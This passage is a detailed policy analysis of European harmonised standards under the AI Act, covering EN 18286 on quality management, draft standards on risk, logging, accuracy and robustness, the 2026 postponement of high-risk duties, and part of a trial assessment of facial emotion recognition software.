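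In that case, JTC 21 would leave the comments for the next version of the standard and start work on that version immediately after publication. CEN and CENELEC called this "an exceptional and temporary measure".

The shortcut did not apply to EN 18286, because the enquiry failed. ETUC reported that the draft had missed both thresholds for approval when the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. Too few national members voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. According to adamleonsmith, 17 organisations with partner or liaison status in JTC 21, including trade unions, consumer representatives and equality bodies, could comment alongside the national bodies. The project editor proposed responses to the comments, and the working group set aside five days in London in early March for anyone who wanted a response reconsidered.

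The failure may well have improved the standard. If the draft had narrowly passed, CEN and CENELEC could have published it unchanged and left all 1,288 comments for a second version, while companies built their quality systems on the first. Instead, JTC 21 had to revise the text and win a formal vote. That vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

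CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) gives 19 October as the date the Commission announced the citation. Less than a year passed between the opening of the enquiry and the citation, even with the extra vote.

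For three months, EN 18286 was an approved European standard without legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) correctly said that citation was still to come. When BSI announced the British edition in July, however, it advertised the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". This was premature, and also too broad because EN 18286 covers only some of the Act's requirements.

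### Quality as compliance with the law

The final text has to be bought, while the October 2025 draft is free to read online. The draft is a good guide to the standard's structure and approach, but JTC 21 may have changed any of its clauses in response to the comments.

The abstract of the final version, in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, shows two changes of scope. The standard is now primarily for organisations that supply high-risk AI systems, whereas the draft was for providers of AI systems in general. The scope still covers defining, implementing and maintaining the quality management system, but no longer mentions improving it. Article 17 does not require continual improvement, so JTC 21 may have cut the text back to the legal requirements.

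CEN-CENELEC's draft uses "quality" in an unusual sense, to mean fulfilling regulatory requirements, above all those of the AI Act. In ISO 9001, the best-known standard for quality management, quality includes what customers expect. Under the draft, the hiring software has poor quality if it keeps no logs, even if every customer is delighted with it. Complaints from recruiters that the software is slow would be a commercial problem for its maker, but not a quality problem in this sense.

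This definition prevents a provider from treating an applicant's rights as one business interest among several, which ISO/IEC 42001 allows. But it also means that a concern from the 2019 ethics guidelines counts as quality only if legislators put it into law. The draft's clause on environmental sustainability, for example, only recommends that providers identify and reduce the environmental impacts of their systems, so a provider could ignore the whole clause and still claim to conform.

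### The compliance strategy

Clause 4 of the draft requires a provider to determine which legal requirements apply to its systems and write a strategy for meeting them. The strategy must address the essential requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy. For each requirement, the provider can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification from the Commission, another standard, or its own technical solution.

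A provider that relies on a cited standard or a common specification mainly has to record which requirements it covers. A provider that uses anything else must identify the remaining requirements, justify its own measures, and supply objective evidence that they are sufficient.

As of December 2026, EN 18286 is still the only standard the Commission has cited, so providers can hardly avoid the longer explanation of how they comply. A maker of hiring software preparing its file would have to argue in its own words that its stop button and its instructions to recruiters satisfy Article 14. If the Commission later cites a standard on human oversight, the company could follow it and replace most of that argument with a reference to the standard.

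### From design to retirement

The draft separates two kinds of risk that companies could easily confuse. Clause 6 covers the risk that the quality management system breaks down, for instance because the only employee who understands the bias tests resigns. Clause 8.1 covers the risk that an AI system harms people. It requires a risk management system for every AI system throughout its life, and mentions prEN 18228, the draft standard on risk management, as one way to set this up.

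In the design phase, the provider must translate the law into features that engineers can build. These "AI system requirements" must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable, and must not contradict each other. For the stop button, the maker of the hiring software might write, "When a recruiter presses stop, the software shall send all unranked applications to the recruiter for manual review." A tester can check whether the software meets this requirement, which isn't possible with the corresponding passage in Article 14. But the draft leaves the wording to the provider, so another provider could write a much weaker requirement.

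Before release, the provider must test whether the system meets its specifications and validate that it suits its intended purpose. Test plans must include numerical limits or other verifiable measures for accepting the results and describe the test conditions so that others can repeat the tests. The provider must also validate modifications that are too small to count as substantial under the Act.

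The clause on data largely repeats a list from Article 17. A provider needs procedures for acquiring, labelling, storing, filtering and retaining data, among other operations. It must also specify how it will destroy or archive data it no longer uses when it retires a system. The detailed rules are in two companion drafts, prEN 18284 on data quality and prEN 18283 on bias.

A company that buys in components remains responsible for them. It must set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor their performance and verify what they deliver. This could be difficult for a small maker of hiring software that rents a language model from a large AI company, since it has little power to inspect how the supplier trained the model. It can still test the model on job applications and refuse a version that performs badly. The AI Act, as amended in July 2026 by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*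 (2026), also requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance that the software maker needs to comply with the Act.

Once a system is on the market, the provider must review both planned and unintended changes to it. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which would be impractical for software that is retrained every month. The AI Act therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment. Under the draft, the provider can set out the expected changes, the data and test limits for accepting them, and the cumulative effect of several updates.

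The maker of the hiring software could, for example, announce monthly retraining and rule out any update that widens the gap in selection rates beyond a fixed limit. This is a sensible way to handle frequent releases, but authorities will need to examine the plan itself, since a loosely worded plan could cover almost any change.

The provider must also monitor each system until it is no longer in use. It must track whether its measures against risk are working and define in advance what counts as a breach of its quality objectives, such as a single serious event or a gradual drift past a threshold. If employers run the hiring software on their own servers, the provider may be unable to observe it directly. In that case, the provider must include appropriate monitoring requirements in the instructions for use where this is necessary to reduce risk.

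The draft is weaker than ISO/IEC 42001 on reporting concerns. ISO/IEC 42001 includes a reporting process among its controls, and a company must justify leaving it out. In the draft, a provider "can" set up such a process but does not have to, so an employee who notices that the software treats disabled applicants badly might have no protected way to report it under the standard. EU and national whistleblower laws may fill this gap.

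### From Article 17 to an auditor's question

Article 17(1)(i) requires procedures for reporting serious incidents, which turns a legal duty into something an auditor can check. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, and infringements of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by hiring software could be one.

Clause 9.5 of the draft requires the provider to have a process for investigating serious incidents. If the provider finds a causal link to its system, or considers one reasonably plausible, it must report the incident to the authorities. The time limit is 2 days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. The provider's procedures must also let deployers report incidents to the provider and suspend use of the system.

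Suppose an employer writes to the maker of its hiring software on 3 March that the software has rejected every applicant over 55 for six months. The maker's records should then include the employer's message, the investigation, the conclusion about the cause, the report to the authority and the correction. An auditor could ask when the maker learned of the problem, when it concluded that the software was a likely cause and when it reported the incident, and then check those dates against the records. If the maker has never had a serious incident, the auditor can still ask who would handle one and how a customer would reach that person.

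The draft does not state when the 15 days begin. Under Article 73 of the Act, they run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. An auditor who relied only on the draft might accept a report that the company sent 15 days after finishing a three-month investigation, although it would be far too late under the law.

The company is also the first to decide whether a serious incident has occurred. Whether the rejections infringed discrimination law is a legal question, and a company that wants to avoid trouble might file the employer's message as an ordinary complaint. An auditor who checks only the incident register would miss that message. A better auditor would also read a sample of complaints and ask why the company did not treat them as incidents.

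### Fundamental rights and the people affected

The draft covers fundamental rights mainly through its definitions. It adopts the AI Act's concept of risk and counts interference with a person's fundamental rights as harm. To judge a harm's severity, a provider should consider how many people it affects, whether it is reversible, and whether it affects children or others at particular risk.

Several requirements build on these definitions. Top management must make someone responsible for ensuring that risk management addresses fundamental rights. The provider must have access to people who understand the relevant legal requirements. In the draft, protecting fundamental rights is also a criterion for whether the quality management system is effective. In the 2022 ISO report on AI ethics, by contrast, human rights were an optional framework for organisations.

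The draft is much less strict about involving the people whose rights are at stake. The table below lists its main provisions on this.

| Provision in the draft | Role of affected people | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle processes (8.2.3) | The provider considers the need to involve them, if applicable | Requirement |
| Instructions for use (8.7.2) | Deployers learn, where applicable, how to let them contribute to monitoring | Requirement |
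| Monitoring (9.4.3) | The provider uses their feedback to track whether its risk measures work | Requirement |
| Review of the quality system (10.2.1.1) | The review procedures cover interested parties, particularly affected people | Requirement |
| Intended purpose (8.3.1.2) | The provider considers consulting them about fundamental rights | Recommendation |
| Validation (8.4.2.2) | The provider considers consulting them about fundamental rights | Recommendation |
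| Annex A | Method for planning, holding and documenting a consultation | Informative |

Of the four requirements, only the one on monitoring clearly obliges a provider to use what affected people tell it, and it applies after the system is on the market. Before release, the provider must consider whether it needs to involve them but can decide that it does not. Consultation would influence the product most at this stage, because this is when the provider defines the system's purpose and decides how much risk is acceptable.

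The recommendation on validation comes with an example about software for recruiting or managing workers, for which "it is essential to consult workers and workers' representatives". An example in a standard is not binding, and the clause above it only recommends that the provider "consider" consultation. A provider of such software could briefly discuss consultation, decide against it and still conform to the draft.

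Annex A of the draft EN 18286 describes a voluntary consultation that applicants might miss. Before design begins, the provider should identify the people its system could harm, with a focus on disadvantaged groups. It should give them enough information to understand the system, ask about their concerns, document the findings and report the outcome back to them. The consultation can also help define which risks are acceptable. If the provider cannot consult affected people directly, it should consider alternatives such as human rights organisations. A team following IEEE 7000, however, has to do some of this work as part of its design process.

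JTC 21 had a legal reason not to require providers to consult affected people. Article 17 does not require it, and a provider might reasonably object if a standard written to help it comply with the law required considerably more than the law does. Still, a provider can hardly assess harm to applicants well if it has never spoken to any. The committee could have required providers that decide against consultation to record their reasons, which would have given auditors a record to check and added little work.

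When CEN-CENELEC announced the approval, it promised consumers "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, took part in the work from the beginning. The promise is plausible for monitoring, testing and incident reporting. But on fairness, the draft mainly ensures that a provider has procedures, and the bias standard would have to supply most of the detailed requirements.

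### What Annex ZA covers

EN 18286 has a narrower legal effect than CEN-CENELEC's article *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it asserts that the standard "changes everything". According to the law firm CMS, auditors and authorities will in practice use Annex ZA to test whether a company's quality management system and technical files cover the relevant obligations.

Annex ZA in the October 2025 draft has a row for each of the thirteen items in Article 17(1) and one for the opening sentence, which requires a quality management system. It also covers Article 72, on monitoring after release, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires providers to draw up technical documentation before release and keep it up to date.

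The presumption in the risk management row applies only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9 of the Act. EN 18286 does not specify such a system in detail, and the Commission has not yet cited a standard that does. For now, a provider has to demonstrate compliance with Article 9 by other means before it can rely on this part of EN 18286.

Article 17(2) allows providers to adapt their quality management system to the size of their organisation, but the draft Annex ZA marks it as "Not covered". Since July 2026, Article 17(2) has expressly mentioned small and medium-sized enterprises and slightly larger companies, although all of them must maintain the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. The European Union's amending regulation also extended a simplified way of meeting the quality management duty from microenterprises to all small and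 medium-sized ones. A company with ten employees that shortens the procedures in EN 18286 may be acting lawfully, but the draft annex gives it no presumption that its shorter version is sufficient.

The table omits some of the draft's binding clauses, including those on staff competence, correcting nonconformities and reviewing the quality management system. A provider must follow them to claim conformity with the whole standard, but the presumption depends only on the clauses in the table. Annex ZA includes two of the four requirements that involve affected people, those on instructions for use and monitoring. It omits the passage on changes determined in advance, so a provider that relies on a plan for such changes has to defend it under the Act itself.

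The European Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, a guide to the review before citation, limits the presumption to the legal requirements that a standard covers. EN 18286 therefore does not help the maker of the hiring software prove that its training data comply with Article 10. The presumption also lasts only while the reference to the standard remains in the Official Journal.

### Whether the presumption extends to Article 17

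A more basic problem is that Article 40(1) of the AI Act, read literally, gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17, the main subject of EN 18286. Under Article 40(1), high-risk AI systems that conform to a cited standard are presumed to meet the requirements of Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15). Article 17 is in Section 3, which covers the obligations of providers, deployers and others.

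The provision is also about AI systems that conform to a standard, whereas EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider's organisation. Of the articles in the draft Annex ZA, only Article 11 is in Section 2. On the narrowest reading, the statutory presumption would cover only one sentence about technical documentation.

The same tension appears in the European Commission's standardisation request. The Commission ties the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15 in a recital, but it also requests a harmonised standard on quality management.

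There are good arguments for a broader reading. The Commission requested, reviewed and cited this standard, which would have had little point if citation gave providers almost no benefit. Its checklist also refers to "legal requirements" in general and mentions essential requirements only as an example. However, neither the checklist nor an Annex ZA written by a standards committee can change the Act.

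The 2026 amending regulation offers some further support for the broader reading. It expanded Article 40(2), the paragraph on standardisation requests, to help companies that must comply with both the AI Act and other EU product laws, such as makers of medical devices that use AI. According to recital 21, the Commission should ask the European standards bodies, without undue delay, for documents that build on the cited standards for both sets of laws. The aim is to avoid duplicate testing, documentation and reporting.

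Recital 21 refers first to companies subject to "requirements or obligations" in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and then to cited standards that give a presumption of conformity with the "requirements or obligations" of the AI Act. This wording most naturally suggests that legislators believed a cited standard could support a presumption for Section 3, including Article 17. However, Article 40(1) already uses the word "obligations" for general-purpose AI models, and the recital may be referring to those. Recitals can also only help to interpret an article, not override its wording, and the addition to Article 40(2) concerns what the Commission must request, not what a provider gains by following a standard.

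A court would probably prefer the broader reading, because the narrow one defeats the purpose of requesting a harmonised standard for quality management. Courts may not have to decide for some time, since Article 17 will not apply to providers of hiring software until December 2027. A provider that has followed EN 18286 faces only a modest practical risk. If it lost the presumption, it would have to prove that its quality management system complies with Article 17, and the records it kept under the standard would be its main evidence.

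## Draft standards for risk, accuracy and robustness, and the postponed deadlines

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work. Other standards have to cover the AI system itself, including how accurate it must be and how it performs under conditions its developers did not expect. JTC 21 has not finished any of these standards.

SC 42 had already surveyed most of these subjects in May 2020 in ISO/IEC TR 24028, a technical report on trustworthiness in AI. The report defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It describes typical threats and engineering mistakes, and ways to make a system accurate, reliable and safe. Its scope excludes setting levels of trustworthiness, so it explains that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier and that countermeasures exist, but not how many such errors make a classifier unfit for sale.

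JTC 21 is now writing requirements on these subjects. Its draft standard on risk requires providers to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it does not set a level either.

### One draft on risk and five on trustworthiness

In February 2026, ETUC described three drafts: prEN 18228 on risk management; prEN 18229-1 on logging, transparency and human oversight; and prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 then split the two trustworthiness drafts, prEN 18229-1 and 18229-2, into more parts. In March, the Serbian standards body ISS listed transparency and human oversight as a separate Part 3 in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). By July, transparency had its own part, as Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) shows. In August, accuracy and robustness became Parts 4 and 5.

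The table shows where each draft stood in late 2026. Each country runs its own public enquiry, so most of the dates come from the German standards body, DIN, in its *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The date for logging comes from CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*.

| Draft | Subject | AI Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Article 9 | German enquiry closed on 11 November 2026 |
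| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Article 12 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Article 13 | German edition of the draft dated January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Article 14 | German enquiry closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Article 15 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Article 15 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |

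The texts on accuracy and robustness are older than their project dates suggest, since the working group had reviewed a combined version by the end of January. Still, none of these six standards will be available by CEN-CENELEC's target of the last quarter of 2026.

The renumbering has also left some misleading references. DIN still lists Part 2 under the title "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency for AI, also points companies to Part 2 for accuracy and robustness. Even the risk management draft cites prEN 18229-1 by its old title, as if it still covered transparency and oversight. An editor can correct these references quickly, but a company preparing its files now could easily buy the wrong document.

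### Why the management standard finished first

The risk and trustworthiness standards may be taking longer because JTC 21 chose to write them alone rather than share the work with ISO and IEC. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the committee declined joint development because of the specifics of the European context. But JTC 21 also wrote EN 18286 without ISO, and that standard finished first. It apparently had no head start, since the same newsletter reports that the committee had only just adopted the proposal for it.

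The difference in subject matter seems more important. A management standard can require a provider to have a testing procedure and keep the results, but an accuracy standard has to define a sound test, both for software that reads X-rays and for software that ranks job applicants. Committees also had decades of experience with management systems.

JTC 21 did have a model for risk management. prEN 18228 follows the established product safety method and takes its concept of a "risk management file" from EN ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. Manufacturers of infusion pumps have long estimated and reduced the probability of an overdose, but they have much less experience estimating the probability of discrimination.

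### Hazard, harm and acceptable risk

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that went to public enquiry, uses the AI Act's concept of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. It expressly excludes risks to the organisation itself.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. Harm includes damage to health and, as in the draft on quality management, "interference with fundamental rights". Under the definition that CEN reproduces in the logging draft, such interference can be psychological, societal or economic, and it counts even if the person never notices it. An applicant rejected by software can therefore suffer harm in this sense even if she doesn't know that software was involved.

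The provider starts from the system's intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. It identifies hazards, works out how they could lead to harm, estimates the risks and compares them with criteria for what is acceptable. It then reduces the risks and evaluates what remains, for each risk and for the system as a whole. After release, the provider collects information from the system's use and acts on it.

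The provider sets the acceptability criteria that determine whether the product can go on sale. The draft requires these criteria to be objective but specifies no acceptable levels. Management must have a policy for establishing the criteria, and an informative annex covers the evidence that can support them.

Annex C, also informative, covers fundamental rights, including how protection varies between rights and the criteria for judging whether an interference is acceptable. A provider must include rights in its risk analysis because the definition of harm includes them. But it can disregard the annex's guidance on acceptable interference and still claim to conform.

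### A model that looks for benefits fraud

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company sells a city a model that looks for fraud among 100,000 households receiving benefits. Somebody is cheating in 2,000 of these households. The model flags 5,000 households, of which 1,200 are cheating and 3,800 are honest. The city stops payments to every flagged household for the six weeks it takes an investigator to examine the case. The AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits as high-risk, so Article 9 would apply.

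In the draft's terms, the hazard is a wrong flag. The hazardous situation arises when the city stops paying an honest family that needs the money for rent. The harm could be eviction, illness caused by stress, or interference with rights such as the rights to social assistance and non-discrimination. The probability that the model flags an honest household is 3,800 in 98,000, or about 4 per cent.

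Under Article 9, the provider must first try to remove or reduce risks through design, and only then rely on other safeguards and on information for the deployer. For example, it could build the software so that a flag opens an investigation but cannot stop a payment. An honest family would still face an unpleasant interview, but would not lose its rent money because of a score. The product safety method works well here because it leads the provider to turn an abstract right into a specific feature, and an auditor can check whether that feature exists.

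The method is less reliable for judging the risk that remains. Suppose 10,000 of the honest households are immigrant families and the model wrongly flags 1,200 of them, or 12 per cent. Among the other 88,000 honest households it wrongly flags 2,600, or 3 per cent. The provider retrains the model, and wrong flags fall to 1,300 among the other households but rise to 1,500 among immigrant families.

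The total has dropped from 3,800 to 2,800. If every wrong flag is equally severe, the overall risk is about a quarter lower. But an honest immigrant family is now ten times as likely as another honest family to come under suspicion, where before it was four times as likely. A court hearing a discrimination claim would compare the groups, and the 1,300 majority households that the new model spares would not make up for the additional 300 immigrant ones. (Physical safety has a version of this problem too. A regulator would want a very good explanation for an airbag that saved more men by killing more women.)

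Probability also works differently for interference with rights than for physical harm. An infusion pump may never harm the patient who uses it, but the fraud model processes personal data about all 100,000 households, so some interference with their privacy is certain. The provider can reduce the interference by using less data, but cannot make it unlikely. Under Article 52 of the EU Charter, the interference is lawful only if it has a basis in law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate. If ordinary spot checks would catch as much fraud, it is hard to call the model necessary, however low its risk score is.

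In 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on a similar Dutch system, SyRI, which linked data from several government bodies to find people likely to commit benefits fraud. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and respect for private life, partly because outsiders could not verify how the system worked. The court weighed one interest against the other, so rights can be part of a trade-off, but it did not do this by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity.

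The people who bear the risk are also often not the ones who benefit. A patient may accept a side effect in return for treatment, but an honest claimant gains little from a fraud model beyond her share of the city's savings, and nobody has asked for her consent.

Providers can therefore treat harm to a right like physical risk when they look for problems and reduce them, but they should not do so when deciding what to accept, at least until someone has established that the interference is lawful. Some rights, such as the prohibition of degrading treatment, allow no balancing. JTC 21 could move this legal check into the binding text by requiring providers to record why they consider each interference they accept lawful and necessary. Auditors could not settle the legal question, but they would notice if nobody had considered it.

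### What the logs have to show

The logging draft is more concrete. It requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The provider must decide how traceable the system's functioning needs to be, based on the hazardous situations it has identified. If the harm in one of these situations is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute it.

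For the fraud model, this could be a long time, since a family might lose its flat in March and not find a lawyer until the following year. The AI Act sets a general minimum of six months for keeping logs, so a city that kept them only that long would have none left to show the lawyer. Under the draft, an auditor could compare the retention period with the provider's own description of the harm.

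The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, and prEN 18228 cite each other as normative references. The logging draft also relies on EN 18286 and on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logs that SC 42 is leading. A provider can hardly apply one of these texts fully before the others are stable, so a delay to one is likely to delay the rest.

### Accuracy and robustness without figures

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) argue that measurement alone cannot establish this level. A developer has to select metrics, balance them against each other, choose the data to measure them on and set a threshold. Each of these choices involves a judgement about which errors matter. Their main example is a melanoma detection app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 per cent. Because melanoma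 is rare, an app that never reported it could be about as accurate.

The fraud model has the same problem. The table compares it with a stricter version, which flags a household only if the score is very high, and with using no model.

| | No flags | Strict version | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households flagged | 0 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Of these, cheating | 0 | 750 | 1,200 |
| Of these, honest | 0 | 750 | 3,800 |
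| Share of all households classified correctly | 98.0% | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Share of fraud found (recall) | 0% | 37.5% | 60% |
| Share of flags that are right (precision) | none | 50% | 24% |

Flagging nobody would give a higher share of correct classifications than the original model, and at least as high a share as the strict version. The city's finance department would probably prefer to judge by recall, which favours the original model, while claimants have more reason to care about precision. Moving from the strict version to the original finds 450 more cases of fraud and puts 3,050 more honest households under suspicion, nearly seven for each additional case. A statistician can calculate this ratio but has no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable.

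Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standard to regulate the procedure and leave these choices to providers, and ultimately to the enforcement authorities. They expect this because standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and because researchers have not agreed on acceptable error rates across so many uses. A provider would still have to list and justify its metrics in its technical documentation, so an authority could at least see what the provider chose.

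Robustness is even harder to specify in general terms. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that one has to say which aspect of a system's performance should stay stable and which disturbances the system should withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, protection against deliberately manipulated inputs is vital for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

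For the fraud model, a likely disturbance is a change in the benefit rules. If parliament introduces a new housing allowance, thousands of honest households will report unusual income. A generic test that adds random errors to the data would probably miss this. A tester would also need to know what should remain stable, since overall precision could stay the same while wrong flags shifted towards one group.

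The international material that Europe has adopted so far does not help much. Tamponi and colleagues describe ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, on the robustness of neural networks, as highly generic. They call it a harmonised standard at one point, but it is only a technical report. They worry that general standards will leave too much to providers' interpretation and allow arbitrary choices.

### Would sector standards fill the gap?

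The usual reply is that a general standard only has to be the first layer. Bisconti and Galisai's sector-specific profiles would supply the missing figures, and Tamponi and colleagues propose something similar. General standards would define principles and terms, while domain standards would identify the relevant risks and guide the choice of tests. A public repository would hold benchmarks and methods, and providers could propose additions, so it could be updated between revisions of a standard. The Commission's request also allows sector-specific specifications where appropriate.

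This would solve much of the robustness problem. Experts on social benefits could list the events that regularly disrupt fraud models, such as rule changes and missing records, and require a test for each. But JTC 21 has not written any such requirements for benefits. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy draft is "not specific to any particular sector". The sector work that legislators ordered in 2026 by changing Article 40(2) concerns products under other EU laws, such as medical devices, and does not include benefits or hiring.

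Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that narrower standards would settle the thresholds. JTC 21 and SC 42 are working on evaluation methods for computer vision and language systems, but they think these documents are just as unlikely to give explicit guidance on value choices. They are probably right about standards organised by technique, since face recognition and crop monitoring systems can use much the same computer vision. Standards organised by use have a better chance. A committee on benefits fraud could require every provider to report how many honest households its system flags for each case of fraud. But a parliament or ministry should probably set the maximum, because voters can hold it responsible.

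### The Commission's review

Drafts that leave so much open may not meet the European Commission's checklist, which rules out arbitrary choices and tests that others cannot reproduce. The Commission told the Ombudsman that when it relied on outside consultants, standards often failed at the end of the process or needed further revision. It applied the checklist to the unfinished AI drafts in February 2025 to catch such problems early.

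JTC 21 later divided the trustworthiness drafts, apparently in response to the problems of structure and scope that this review found, though the published record does not establish the reason. The risk and logging drafts refer to each other, which shows that the committee still needs to take care that its standards fit together. The level of detail is the hardest problem to fix, because adding detail would require the committee to make more of the choices it has so far left to providers.

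Reproducibility is a fairly weak safeguard here. Once the provider of the fraud model has fixed the data and metric, any competent laboratory can repeat the test and get 95.4 per cent, but that figure is still a poor guide to whether the city should use the model.

If the Commission reads the rule against arbitrary choices as excluding every standard that lets a provider set its own limit, prEN 18228 would fail, because its scope clause does not specify acceptable risk levels. A milder reading would allow choices that the provider has to justify by objective criteria. This reading seems more likely because the Commission has already cited EN 18286, whose 2025 draft left the numerical limits for test results to the provider.

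prEN 18228 also has a clause on staff competence and several on management, although the checklist calls for requirements on the product. As with quality management, the Act itself makes this hard to avoid, because Article 9 requires a risk management system.

### New dates for the high-risk duties

The duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or public benefits, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

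In the recitals, the European Union gave the late standards as a main reason for the postponement, along with the late appointment of national authorities and delays in setting up conformity assessment. Legislators concluded that keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably. There is a reasonable case for this, because without standards a large company can pay lawyers and statisticians to defend its own method, while a small one may leave the market. Authorities in the 27 member states might also have interpreted "appropriate" accuracy differently.

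In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, and no later than the two new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. Companies can therefore plan for a firm date, but the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

Digital rights groups opposed the postponement, and the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about it in a joint opinion in January 2026. The basic objection is that standards are voluntary. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, legal requirements under the EU's approach to product law are supposed to be precise enough for providers and authorities to assess compliance without a standard. If the AI Act's requirements are not precise enough, critics can fairly reply that the people subject to these systems are bearing the consequences of a drafting problem they did not cause.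 Data protection and discrimination law still protect them, but those laws do not oblige the provider of the fraud model to keep a risk management file or build in a stop button.

The postponement also covers duties that companies can meet without a technical standard. Legislators postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III together, and Section 3 includes the duty of employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system on them. A delay limited to the requirements that depend on tests would have been easier to defend.

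The postponement also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exception. A system on the market before the new date can stay there without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. Under the 2026 recitals, the provider can also keep selling new units of the same type and model. A maker of hiring software that releases a product in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without a conformity assessment. Software usually changes often, so few products will keep this advantage for long, but it gives companies a reason to release early and to put off redesigns that would make the system safer. The exception is narrower for the fraud model, because the Act as adopted in 2024 requires older systems meant for public authorities to comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

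### If the standards are still late

If the risk management standard moves at the same pace as EN 18286, counting from the opening of the German enquiry, it would gain legal effect in late August 2027, about three months before the first deadline. At that pace, if the enquiry on the accuracy standard opened at the beginning of January 2027, the standard would be cited in mid-December, two weeks after the deadline. The accelerated procedure could save some months if the drafts pass at the first attempt.

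Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications in place of standards if, among other grounds, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver a standard that does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. The Commission must also not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed their deadline, so the dispute would be about what counts as a reasonable period. A provider that follows a common specification gains a presumption of conformity, while one that does not must justify its own solution as at least equivalent. This requirement gives a common specification somewhat more force than a standard.

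The European Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It mentioned guidance instead for gaps caused by delay, and said that any alternative had to be available by the time the duties apply.

Guidance is quicker to write, and a provider would be unwise to ignore advice from the body that interprets the Act, but following it gives no presumption of conformity. In Spain, AESIA's guide to robustness already offers practical, non-binding recommendations for use until the harmonised standards arrive. A company that relied on such guidance would have better advice than TR 24028 offered in 2020, but would still have to prove on its own that its system complies.

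Officials drafting a common specification for accuracy would face the same value choices between recall and precision as JTC 21, but they would have a clearer mandate to choose, because representatives of the member states vote on such acts. If the EU wants to limit how many honest households a fraud model may flag, a common specification is a more suitable place for that limit than a standard written by a technical committee.

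## Assessing a single system: a trial on facial emotion recognition

Until the European standards arrive, a developer can assess a system against a catalogue of criteria from another source. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports a trial of this approach on software that infers emotions from people's faces. Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, the assessment examined how well one system works.

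The software is part of RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A viewer stands in front of a screen while a webcam records their face, and the story changes depending on the emotion the software detects. The original software, EmoPy, was no longer maintained, so in an earlier assessment the researchers could only list its faults. This time they rebuilt the model from its published descriptions and results, which allowed them to correct the faults and assess it again.

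### Six dimensions, two of them tested

Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, published its AI Assessment Catalogue in February 2023, before the EU had finalized the text of the AI Act. The catalogue works like a detailed questionnaire on six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Assessors rate the risk in each dimension, then collect evidence to argue that the system meets each relevant criterion.

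Autischer and colleagues assessed only reliability and fairness, both of which they rated as medium risk. Other dimensions also carried medium risk, but the researchers ran out of time to assess them. They therefore did not determine whether the installation handles recordings of visitors' faces lawfully, or how much control visitors have over its use of those recordings.

### What the tests found

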